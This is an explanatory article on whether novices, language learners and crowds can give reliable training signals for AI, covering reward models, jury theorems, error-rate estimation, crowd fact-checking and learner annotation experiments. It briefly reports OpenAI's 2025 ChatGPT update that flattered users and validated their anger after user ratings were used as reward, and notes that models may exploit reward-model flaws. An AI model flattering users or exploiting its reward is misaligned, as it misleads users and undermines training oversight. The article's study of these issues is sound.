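# Can novices and learners supply a reliable training signal for AI oversight?

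## What does it mean for novices to train an AI, and why would anyone ask them to?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. This gives it fluent language and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to answer questions correctly or helpfully. Developers add that tendency afterwards, relying for much of the work on people who write good answers for the model to imitate, mark answers as wrong, or pick the better of two. A training signal is any information used during training to indicate which outputs are better, and an annotator is a person who labels, rates or corrects data for this purpose.

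Many annotators are novices, people who judge or produce work in a subject without expert knowledge of it. Some are learners, who are studying the subject and whose exercises also serve as data. How much novices' mistakes matter depends on how their judgments are used.

### From one click to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a comparison from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied with only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. This kind of choice, called a preference comparison, does not record the person's reason. The person may have known that Zuma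 left office in 2018, or may have known nothing about South African politics and liked the longer, more careful reply.

Developers collect thousands of such comparisons and fit a reward model to them. This is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score, adjusted so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

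P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point corresponds to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these percentages unchanged.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads these answers one by one. The click about South Africa now slightly influences answers about other subjects, through whatever pattern the reward model learned from it, which might be "name the right person" or "sound careful". Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a model trained without one may exploit the reward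 model's flaws and get no better.

A small group of people can supply enough feedback to improve a model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The training data contained written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of model answers for 33,000. Each ranking covered between four and nine answers, so it yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had not gone through this training.

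Non-experts were part of the method from early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a way for ordinary users to teach behavior they could recognize but not demonstrate. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds. Training required human feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

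### Labels and demonstrations

Simpler methods train the model directly on the annotator's output, which can be a label or a demonstration. A label assigns an item to a category, such as "cat" for a photograph or "negative" for a review. A demonstration is a complete answer for the model to imitate. Both train the model to reproduce any errors in that output. If a student of Korean writes a wrong verb ending in a sample translation, the model trains toward that ending.

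It is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, adds that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so a model can learn something useful from a well-judged pair even when both answers are wrong. This is a large part of the attraction for anyone hoping to use novices. However, mistaken preferences are harder to find than mistakes in written answers, because an editor might notice a wrong verb ending in the data, while a preference is recorded only as a click.

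Current systems mix these methods. In 2025 OpenAI said it trained its models on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and then used reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. Some newer techniques learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, but Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that they raise nearly all the same questions about annotators. AI models now also supply many of the comparisons, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems. In mathematics, a program can often check the answer. Human judgment matters most on tasks that can't be checked this way.

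### Four kinds of novice

Learners know some of the subject, and they label data as part of their studies or because they hope to improve by doing it. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026), data science students at two universities, in the Netherlands and Denmark, rated whether photographs of skin lesions showed no hair, some hair or a lot. They worked in small groups on sets of 100 or 200 images. The students were learning data science but were novices in dermatology, which is presumably one reason they rated hair instead of making diagnoses. For *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), Yoo, Putri and colleagues recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian and had them label texts in the language they were studying.

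Players come for the game and may know nothing about the underlying task when they start, so they have to learn it by playing. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Madge and colleagues to train non-experts through the levels of a language game, taking account of both the player's ability and the difficulty of the text.

Crowd workers train AI systems for money, and what they know varies widely. The contractors who compared robot clips had two sentences of instruction. OpenAI's contractors passed a screening test, completed training, worked from detailed written guidelines and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. A worker may also be an expert in another subject, because "novice" refers only to a person's knowledge of the subject at hand.

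Users who click an approval button came for an answer or for company, and mostly do not think of themselves as annotators. They know best what they wanted, but they often ask factual questions because they do not know the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta recorded thumbs up and down, "love" reactions, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and Meta kept the preferences of trained annotators as its main reward. It used only two of the user signals, continuing and thumbs up, to help select training examples.

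### The case for asking them, and the worry

Expert labor is expensive and scarce. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an article in The Star about white-collar professionals who train AI, reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000 and notes that buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Companies such as Scale AI, Toloka and Turing are nonetheless turning from low-cost clickworkers to specialists, according to The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*, so relying on novices would go against the industry trend.

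The argument for using novices is strongest where experts are hard to find at any price. Yoo and colleagues observe that researchers struggle to recruit native speakers of many languages, while people studying those languages may be within reach. Learners can also benefit in a way that experts wouldn't, since in Yoo and colleagues' experiment their vocabulary and grammar tended to improve as they labeled. The language app Duolingo originally aimed for a similar exchange, in which learners would translate the web. Scale is another reason to use novices, because a popular product routinely produces millions of interactions and no company could hire experts to judge them all.

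One objection to using novices is that the model may learn their mistakes. A pupil's wrong answer normally affects only that pupil's mark, but as training data it can affect what a model tells everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an example involving user ratings. The company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It judged that the user feedback, in combination with other changes, had probably amplified the problem.

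### Errors that scatter and errors that people share

How far the worry is justified depends on the kind of mistake. Random errors vary from person to person and tend to cancel out when averaged. If ten parents time the same school race with hand-held stopwatches, some will press the button a little early and some a little late, and the average of their times will probably be closer to the truth than most of the individual times. Systematic errors lean the same way across people, so a larger crowd does not remove them. If you ask a crowd far from Australia to name its capital, many will say Sydney instead of Canberra, and hardly anyone will make an opposite mistake to balance them. When most novices hold the same false belief, and so get the same item wrong in the same way, they have a shared misconception.

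The reward model formula shows how careless errors and sincere false beliefs affect training. Suppose, using invented figures, that annotators compare "Canberra" with "Sydney". If all of them know the answer but one in five clicks the wrong button, 80% of the comparisons favor Canberra, and the best-fitting scores put it ahead by about 1.4 points. If carelessness rises until only 60% favor Canberra, its lead shrinks to about 0.4, a weaker signal that still favors the right answer. But if 70% sincerely believe in Sydney, the fitted scores put Sydney ahead by about 0.85, and more comparisons from the same population only make that wrong estimate more precise. Whether many unreliable judges can together produce a reliable label depends on how their errors are correlated.

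Designers have found it easier to allow for occasional random errors than for consistent ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers completely at random 10% of the time. This keeps an occasional slip from influencing the reward model too much, but it doesn't account for a person who reliably prefers the worse clip.

Agreement between annotators does not reveal the second kind either. In the InstructGPT project, the screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group hired without the screening test agreed on 77.3%. The higher figure doesn't show that the unscreened group judged better, because annotators also agree when they share a mistaken belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

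### Questions of fact and questions of value

People sometimes disagree about a label without anyone being wrong. Raumanns and colleagues illustrate this with four animal photographs and two tasks. People nearly always agree on whether each photograph shows a cat or a dog, and anyone who dissents is wrong, so that disagreement is noise to remove. They differ on whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful, and it is not obvious that anybody is mistaken. This disagreement may be information about how people see the picture.

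Coyne applies this to choosing annotators. The correct dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, so annotators who check a model's answer serve as evidence and should be people who know. Whether it is offensive to repeat a crude word from a popular song depends on a community's standards, and the natural way to learn those is to ask a representative sample of its members. Whether the model should sound excited or neutral is largely up to its designers, and annotators only extend the designers' taste to more cases. Coyne's hardest example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although there is a fact about who won, Coyne holds that the decision to speak or refuse calls for democratic input, with annotators acting as a kind of small legislature.

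A layperson may therefore be the right person to ask, but being a layperson is not enough. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no special authority, and that a group has it only if it is a random or representative selection of the public and has the designers' consent. A class of language students is not such a selection, and neither are the users who happen to press a feedback button. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

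One click often mixes the two sorts of question. The person comparing the answers about South Africa was judging fact and tone together. A novice can be right about which reply is more courteous and wrong about who is president, but the comparison records only a single preference. Coyne's remedy is to split the judgment up and collect each part from whoever is suited to it.

### When everyone is a novice

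The problem also affects people with training. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the problem: making limited human oversight go far enough (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and supervising systems that may surpass their supervisors at most of the relevant skills (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies both difficulties in AI agents, which can act faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the aim as accurate supervision for training, even on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Proposed methods include aids for the judge, such as a debate between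 two AI systems, but *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

A specialist who has to grade work beyond her own ability is in much the same position as a student grading a textbook answer. Experiments with novices therefore have a second use, as a way to study the specialist's problem while an expert can still check how often the grader was right.

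A training signal is reliable if, after the annotators' judgments are combined and checked, it is accurate enough that the model trained on it does the task well. Individual annotators can therefore be wrong often without making the signal unreliable. Christiano and colleagues could test this directly because their games and robot tasks had a true score, which they hid from the learning program and kept for evaluation. Between thirty minutes and five hours of a non-expert's comparisons was enough for most of the tasks, and on some the program did better with human feedback than with the true score. Most work that people want from a language model has no such score, so researchers usually measure both the annotators and the trained model against reference labels, which are answers that experts have set as correct.

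## When do many unreliable judges add up to a reliable label?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how often a majority vote gives the correct verdict. His jury theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. It assumes that every judge has the same probability *p* of being right, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so that learning that one judge got an item wrong gives no clue about how the others did. For an odd number of judges *n*, which rules out ties, the majority is right with probability

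P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*.

If seven judges are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly four are right is 22.7%. The chance is 31.8% for exactly five, 24.7% for six and 8.2% for all seven. Any of these results gives a correct majority, so the majority is right 87.4% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such judges to repeated tosses of one coin biased toward the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely most of them are to come up "correct", and with enough tosses this is nearly certain.

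By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each of the seven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29.0% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further.

### What a shared misconception does to the vote

Novices are seldom equally accurate on every item. Suppose each student in a group is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which touch on a misconception. Each student's overall accuracy is again 70%, since 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. This table compares the majority's accuracy in that group with its accuracy in two groups where each student's accuracy is the same on every item.

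| Judges per item | Each right 70% of the time on every item | Each right 40% of the time on every item | Each right 80% of the time on four fifths of items, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 76.0% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 29.0% | 79.9% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 22.9% | 80.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% | 80.3% |

With seven students, the majority is right on 96.7% of the ordinary items and only 12.6% of the misconceived ones, for an overall accuracy of 79.9%. Overall accuracy rises slightly to a peak at 13 students and then settles at 80%, because a very large group gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misconceived item wrong. With 25 students, about one label in five would be wrong, whereas a project manager who knew only that the students averaged 70% and assumed independent errors would expect 98% of the labels to be correct.

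It is hard to tell from the votes alone when the majority is wrong. In a large group, about 80% of students choose the right answer on an ordinary item, and about 70% choose the wrong answer on a misconceived one. With only seven students per item, a five-to-two vote could easily come from either kind of item.

Judges who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share other influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of misleading evidence, concepts, and even the noise and heat in a room. Two students who have never met may have learned the same oversimplified rule from the same textbook. Theorists can repair Condorcet's result by assuming that judges are independent once all these common influences are fixed, but then the judges have to be right more than half the time under every combination of influences, including the misleading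 ones. According to the entry, these independence and accuracy assumptions are almost never justified together.

Experts are also prone to this. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to guess the price range of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the panel's majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Each person had probably reasoned sensibly that most artworks are not expensive. But the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person, so it outweighed what individuals had seen in the particular work.

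### Estimating each judge's reliability without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careful judge and a careless one the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do better even when nobody knows the right answers. Their problem was medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true state is often unavailable. Their method, now common in crowdsourcing, goes back and forth between two unknowns, the labels and the judges' error rates:

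1. Give each item a provisional label, usually the majority's answer.
2. Compare each judge's answers with the provisional labels, and estimate how often that judge gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Estimate the labels again, now giving more weight to the judges who appear more reliable. Each item gets a probability for every possible label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

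Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that runs the method, describes each judge with an error matrix, a table of the probability of each answer for each true label. This is more informative than a single accuracy score. Suppose a student recognizes 95% of harmless skin lesions but only 60% of dangerous ones. She is 12 times as likely to answer "dangerous" for a dangerous lesion as for a harmless one (60% against 5%). Her "harmless" is weaker evidence, because she is only about 2.4 times as likely to give that answer for a harmless lesion as for a dangerous one (95% against 40%). The method therefore gives her "dangerous" more weight than her "harmless", whereas a majority vote counts them equally.

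For a judge who is equally accurate on both labels, the weight of a vote is simple to calculate. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, give it as

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% judge outweighs five 60% judges. A judge who guesses at random gets zero. A judge who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

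The method can therefore correct one person's systematic error, such as a student marking every borderline lesion as dangerous, but not an error that most of the judges share. Suppose one expert and six novices label 100 items. The expert labels them all correctly. The novices agree with her on 80, but a shared misconception leads them all to give the same wrong labels to the other 20. The majority's answers become the provisional labels, so the expert appears to have made 20 mistakes and the novices none. In the next round, her vote counts for less than any of theirs. The procedure ends with the same 20 wrong labels as a simple majority vote, and assigns them high confidence.

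More data of the same kind would not help, because the method uses only the pattern of agreement between judges, and people also agree when they share a false belief. The statistical model rules out shared false beliefs by assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. With two possible labels, the model also fits the votes exactly as well if every label is reversed and each judge's accuracy is flipped, so that 70% becomes 30%. Starting from the majority's answers amounts to assuming that most people are right most of the time.

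### Check items

Some answers from outside the group can break this circle. A check item is a question with a known reference label, mixed into the ordinary work to measure an annotator's accuracy. In the example above, even a few check items on the topic the six novices misunderstood would show that they were wrong and the expert was right.

Snow and colleagues measured the benefit with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They estimated each worker's error rates from items that experts had already labeled, then weighted the worker's votes on other items accordingly. Compared with a plain majority vote, the weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they decided which of two events in a text happened first.

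A manager needs many check items to estimate one person's accuracy precisely. A worker whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score 60% or 80% on a set of 20. The results are more useful when the manager looks at each item across the whole group, because a question that 50 out of 60 people got wrong suggests a shared misconception or an unclear question. However, check items can reveal a misconception only if it affects at least one of them. If a misconception affects one item in a hundred, a random set of 20 check items has an 82% chance of including none of the affected items.

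The reference label may also be wrong. In another of Snow and colleagues' tasks, ten workers read passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or the head of another country. The majority disagreed with the experts' label on one passage out of 177, by nine votes to one. That passage was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, and the experts had labeled him the head of a company. A lopsided vote against a reference label is a good reason to recheck it, though the vote alone does not show who made the mistake.

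### The answer that is more popular than expected

Prelec and colleagues found a way to recover some right answers from a crowd whose majority is wrong, without reference labels. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer it. The organizer then picks the answer that received more votes than people predicted, which Prelec and colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

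The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, presumably because they know it as a large, historic city in the state. A minority say no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who say no expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower than the average prediction, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" gets more votes than predicted, so the rule keeps the majority's answer, which is correct.

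Asking people how confident they were would not have solved the problem, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

Their argument for using predictions compares two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital in the actual world, where it isn't, and that 90% would say so in a world where it was. People know both percentages but don't know which world they live in, so their predictions of the vote fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction, and this shortfall shows that Philadelphia is not the capital.

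The argument depends on three conditions. First, somebody in the crowd must have evidence for the right answer, because the rule can only bring out existing knowledge. If all the evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be false. Second, people must have some idea of how others will answer. Someone who finds this too hard may predict an even split, and if everyone did so, the surprisingly popular answer would always be the majority's answer. Third, people must report their predictions honestly. Anyone who wants a particular answer to win can improve its chances by predicting few votes for it, which is a concern on controversial subjects.

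Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions, the one study that used Mechanical Turk workers. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was near an even split (40% to 60%), compared with 22% of the items in the other studies, so the rule had fewer chances to overturn a wrong majority. The rule also needs information that ordinary preference comparisons lack, since nobody asks the annotators to predict what other people would choose.

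### How many non-experts match one expert?

On some tasks, novices' errors vary enough to largely cancel out, so a handful of novices can replace an expert. Snow and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and to rate how positive or negative each headline was overall. Ten workers rated every headline on every scale, giving 7,000 ratings for two dollars. Six experts had already rated the same headlines, so Snow and colleagues could compare how closely the average of several workers and the ratings of a single expert each followed the other experts' ratings.

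One worker was usually worse than one expert, but on average four workers together did as well. The number needed varied widely by emotion, from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert. Because the figure of four is an average over these particular scales, it is a poor guide to any other task.

Snow and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which was also lenient in one important respect. Correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall perfectly together and 0 when they are unrelated, so it would have been the same if every worker had rated every headline 20 points too angry. The result shows that the workers ranked headlines much as the experts did, but not whether the workers' ratings were too high or too low overall.

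Experts have biases too. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to rate the emotion in headlines. On five of the seven scales, it did better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this is because the workers' ratings came from several people, whose biases partly canceled out, while the expert's bias affected the whole set.

### Two crowds that judged the news

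News articles are a harder test, because whoever writes a false story usually wants it to look true. The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess of an ox's weight by visitors to a country fair was only a pound off. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021) points out that the ox had no incentive to hide its weight. A well-made false story misleads all its readers in the same direction, so they make the same error.

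In 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users, according to *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies from 2022 to 2025. The review found that community checking is faster and easier to scale, while professionals are generally more trusted but often slow. Another review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, is more optimistic about crowds. The disagreement goes back to two experiments from 2021.

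In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk on 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles, using software that favored widely shared posts, civic and health topics, and stories it predicted were misleading. The participants saw only the headline and opening sentence of each article and spent about 36 seconds on it. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each in the trial round.

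The three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. When participants could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. With 26 people, the crowd rated a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. That figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and below 80% for the rest.

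Individual participants still misjudged many headlines. Allen and colleagues also tried using only the half who knew more about politics. This did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, though it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers. In a large enough crowd, the less knowledgeable people did little harm because their errors mostly canceled out.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favorable result with 135 articles. Every day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and without a clear leaning. They sent the full articles to about 90 American adults and to professional fact-checkers, who had to reply within 72 hours of publication. The reference label was the fact-checkers' most common verdict. The most common answer in an ordinary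 crowd matched it on fewer than 63% of the articles, and choosing only people with high political knowledge raised this to 64%. A single fact-checker matched the verdict of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Machine learning methods that used the crowd's answers as input came closer, at 68% against 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

In *A Modest Ox*, members of Godel's team suggest that the choice of articles could explain much of the difference. Godel and colleagues took all their articles from low-quality sites, while Allen and colleagues' set included mainstream news, which Godel's team had found in preliminary research to be easier for ordinary people to judge. Their second explanation is timing. Many of the articles in Allen and colleagues' set were months or years old, so the facts were well established, whereas Godel and colleagues' participants often had to judge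 a story before any fact-checking organization had looked at it.

A third experiment tested part of this. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had one pool of Mechanical Turk workers and four journalists rate 368 articles taken from the two earlier projects. They measured both the crowd and the journalists by how well their ratings predicted those of a journalist left out of the comparison. The results were broadly similar for the two sets of articles. On the articles from low-quality sites, the workers agreed less with the journalists, but the journalists also agreed less with one another, and a large enough panel of workers still outperformed three journalists. Those articles seem to have been harder for everyone to judge, so article choice is a weak explanation for why Godel and colleagues' crowd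 did worse than the professionals.

Timing is still a possible explanation. Resnick and colleagues' workers rated the articles weeks to months after publication, when anyone could look up what had happened since. Their success therefore doesn't show how well a crowd would do in the first three days. This matters for AI training because annotators judging an answer about a recent event may all have seen the same early, mistaken reports.

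Some of the gap may also come from how the two teams scored the crowd and the fact-checkers. Resnick and colleagues point out that Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other, whose ratings are noisier than an average. When both were compared with a single fact-checker, the crowd did slightly worse than the professional. In Godel and colleagues' study, a crowd of 25 scored about 62% and a fact-checker about 69%, but with only 135 articles, each figure could be off by about eight points by chance. The two experiments' findings are therefore closer than their headline results, and both are consistent with a crowd that does almost as well as a single professional.

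Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth, an offset shared by the rater's group, and individual noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the offset. Their data show both effects. When workers had searched for evidence before rating, the ratings of two random workers correlated at 0.47, while the averages of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94. But when one group of 18 was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation was only 0.88. A balanced panel can cancel out political leanings that run in opposite directions, but not a mistake that liberals and conservatives both make.

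In the same experiment, large panels did worse when workers read shared evidence than when they searched for their own. One group only read the article and rated it, and about eight of these workers matched one journalist. A second group also had to search the web and submit a link to the best evidence they found. A third group, instead of searching, read up to four of the second group's links. Workers who read the shared links agreed with one another more than those who searched, and individually they predicted a journalist's rating about as well. But about 15 workers who searched matched a panel of three journalists, while even 54 who read shared links did not.

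Resnick and colleagues, whose study Facebook funded, think that reading the same few links led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging could not remove. Part of the advantage of searching may have come from who stayed in the study. More people dropped out or failed the entry quiz when the task included a search, and those who remained may have been more diligent. The researchers suspect that the best procedure would have people search for themselves and also look at links found by others, especially people with different politics.

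## How accurate are people who are still learning the subject?

Duolingo began as an attempt to fund free language lessons by having learners translate real texts from the web as practice. Learners who got stuck could point at a word to see possible translations, and the program caught obvious mistakes. In June 2012, Carnegie Mellon University (2012) announced that test users had already translated tens of millions of sentences. It said that Duolingo's creators, Luis von Ahn and Severin Hacker, both computer scientists at the university, had found the results as good as professional translations and far better than automatic ones, but it gave no figures to support this.

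In early 2014, Merz described in the translators' magazine *The Linguist* how Duolingo's system worked for two paying customers, CNN and BuzzFeed. Duolingo's users were translating 60 articles a day for BuzzFeed and 10 for CNN. Dozens of people worked on each article, translating single sentences and rating one another's versions. An algorithm chose the best version, and a native-speaking editor at BuzzFeed checked the article before publication. Critics in the translation industry still expected poor results from anonymous, unvetted translators.

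BuzzFeed's translators were learning English and translated from it into their native Spanish, French or Portuguese, so they might misread the English but were unlikely to make grammatical mistakes in their own language. The ratings, the algorithm and the editor also affected the published article, so a good article was little evidence that any one learner translated accurately.

### Why Duolingo gave up translation

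Duolingo had dropped its translation business by about 2016. Cem Kansu, the company's chief product officer, later gave two reasons on the Sub Club Podcast. Somebody else would always translate for a little less, and, more fundamentally in his view, "the translation quality of a language learner is actually not great". Duolingo had to add procedures to improve the translations, which drew effort away from teaching. Kansu joined around the time of the change, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

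Von Ahn has said less about quality. In the Associated Press' *Duolingo CEO says language app rooted in bigger mission*, he said only that advertising turned out to be "much better". In a talk at Stanford's business school, published by McDowell (2025), he recalled that Duolingo had no revenue in 2016, when an investor told him that it had to make money. The company then turned to advertisements and subscriptions.

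Other explanations are guesses. *Learning New Lessons at Duolingo* (2018), a student paper from Harvard Business School, suggests that the site had too few advanced learners, that it could not control how much unpaid users translated, and that few publishers needed the service. It also reports a price of 4 cents a word, against an industry standard of 6 to 10 cents, and notes that the company had not explained its change of direction in any detail.

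The claim of 2012 and Kansu's later remark may both be true. A sentence that many learners have translated and rated could match a professional's version even if most individual attempts were poor. In that case, learners could reach professional quality, but the work required made the translations a bad business. Neither man published an error rate, so the evidence on learners' accuracy has to come from experiments.

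### Thirty-six learners and four language tasks

Yoo and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian had a basic, intermediate or advanced command of the language, and each worked on two of four tasks:

- **Sentiment:** decide whether a review is positive or negative.
- **Inference:** decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
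- **Names:** mark the names of people, places and other entities in a text.
- **Comprehension:** mark the words in a passage that answer a question.

Each task had 120 items in each language, spread over six days. Half the learners could use a dictionary, and the other half saw a machine translation beside the text. Three native speakers of each language labeled the same items.

The learners scored 7.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.53 for the native speakers. They took an average of 6.7 minutes to label ten items, and the native speakers took 4.1. Answers in the names and comprehension tasks could earn partial credit, so the average scores are not simple counts of correct labels.

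Dictionaries helped more than translations overall (7.72 versus 7.31), but learners of English did slightly better with translations. Yoo and colleagues suggest giving translations only for languages where machine translation is reliable, and dictionaries where it is weaker.

The average score out of 10 depended on both the task and the learner's level:

| Task | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced | Native speakers |
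|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Inference | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Names | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Comprehension | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

On sentiment and comprehension, intermediate learners scored 1.3 points higher than beginners, and advanced learners did about as well as intermediate ones. Yoo and colleagues also sorted the items by difficulty, using measures such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Beginners tended to fail on the harder items, while the other two groups were about equally accurate at every level of difficulty.

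Inference did not follow this pattern. Beginners scored higher than the other learners, and even native speakers got nearly a quarter of the items wrong. Knowing the language better evidently did not help much with what made this task hard. However, each figure in the table comes from only about six learners, so one careless or talented person could account for some of the smaller differences.

### Which mistakes survived a vote

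After majority voting, the learners' labels were wrong on an average of 21.5 items out of 120. Yoo and colleagues give 19 for the native speakers, though their detailed results average 19.5. The comparison slightly favors the learners, because six of them voted on each item and three native speakers did. When only three learners voted, their majority labels were wrong on 22 or 23 items.

Voting removed about a third of the learners' mistakes on the sentiment and inference tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong, so those mistakes behaved like random errors. The average learner's accuracy on sentiment implies about 25 mistakes in 120 items, and voting reduced this to about 16. On inference, it reduced about 40 mistakes to 27. The native speakers gained very little, going from 12 mistakes to about 10 on sentiment and from 29 to 28 on inference. After voting, the learners were no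 worse than the native speakers on inference.

Some of the remaining mistakes were probably not the learners' fault. In one English item, the first sentence described people standing at a street corner in France, and the second said that some people were touring a factory. The reference label was "contradiction", but the learners and the native speakers all chose "neutral". Their answer is reasonable, because the two sentences may be about different people.

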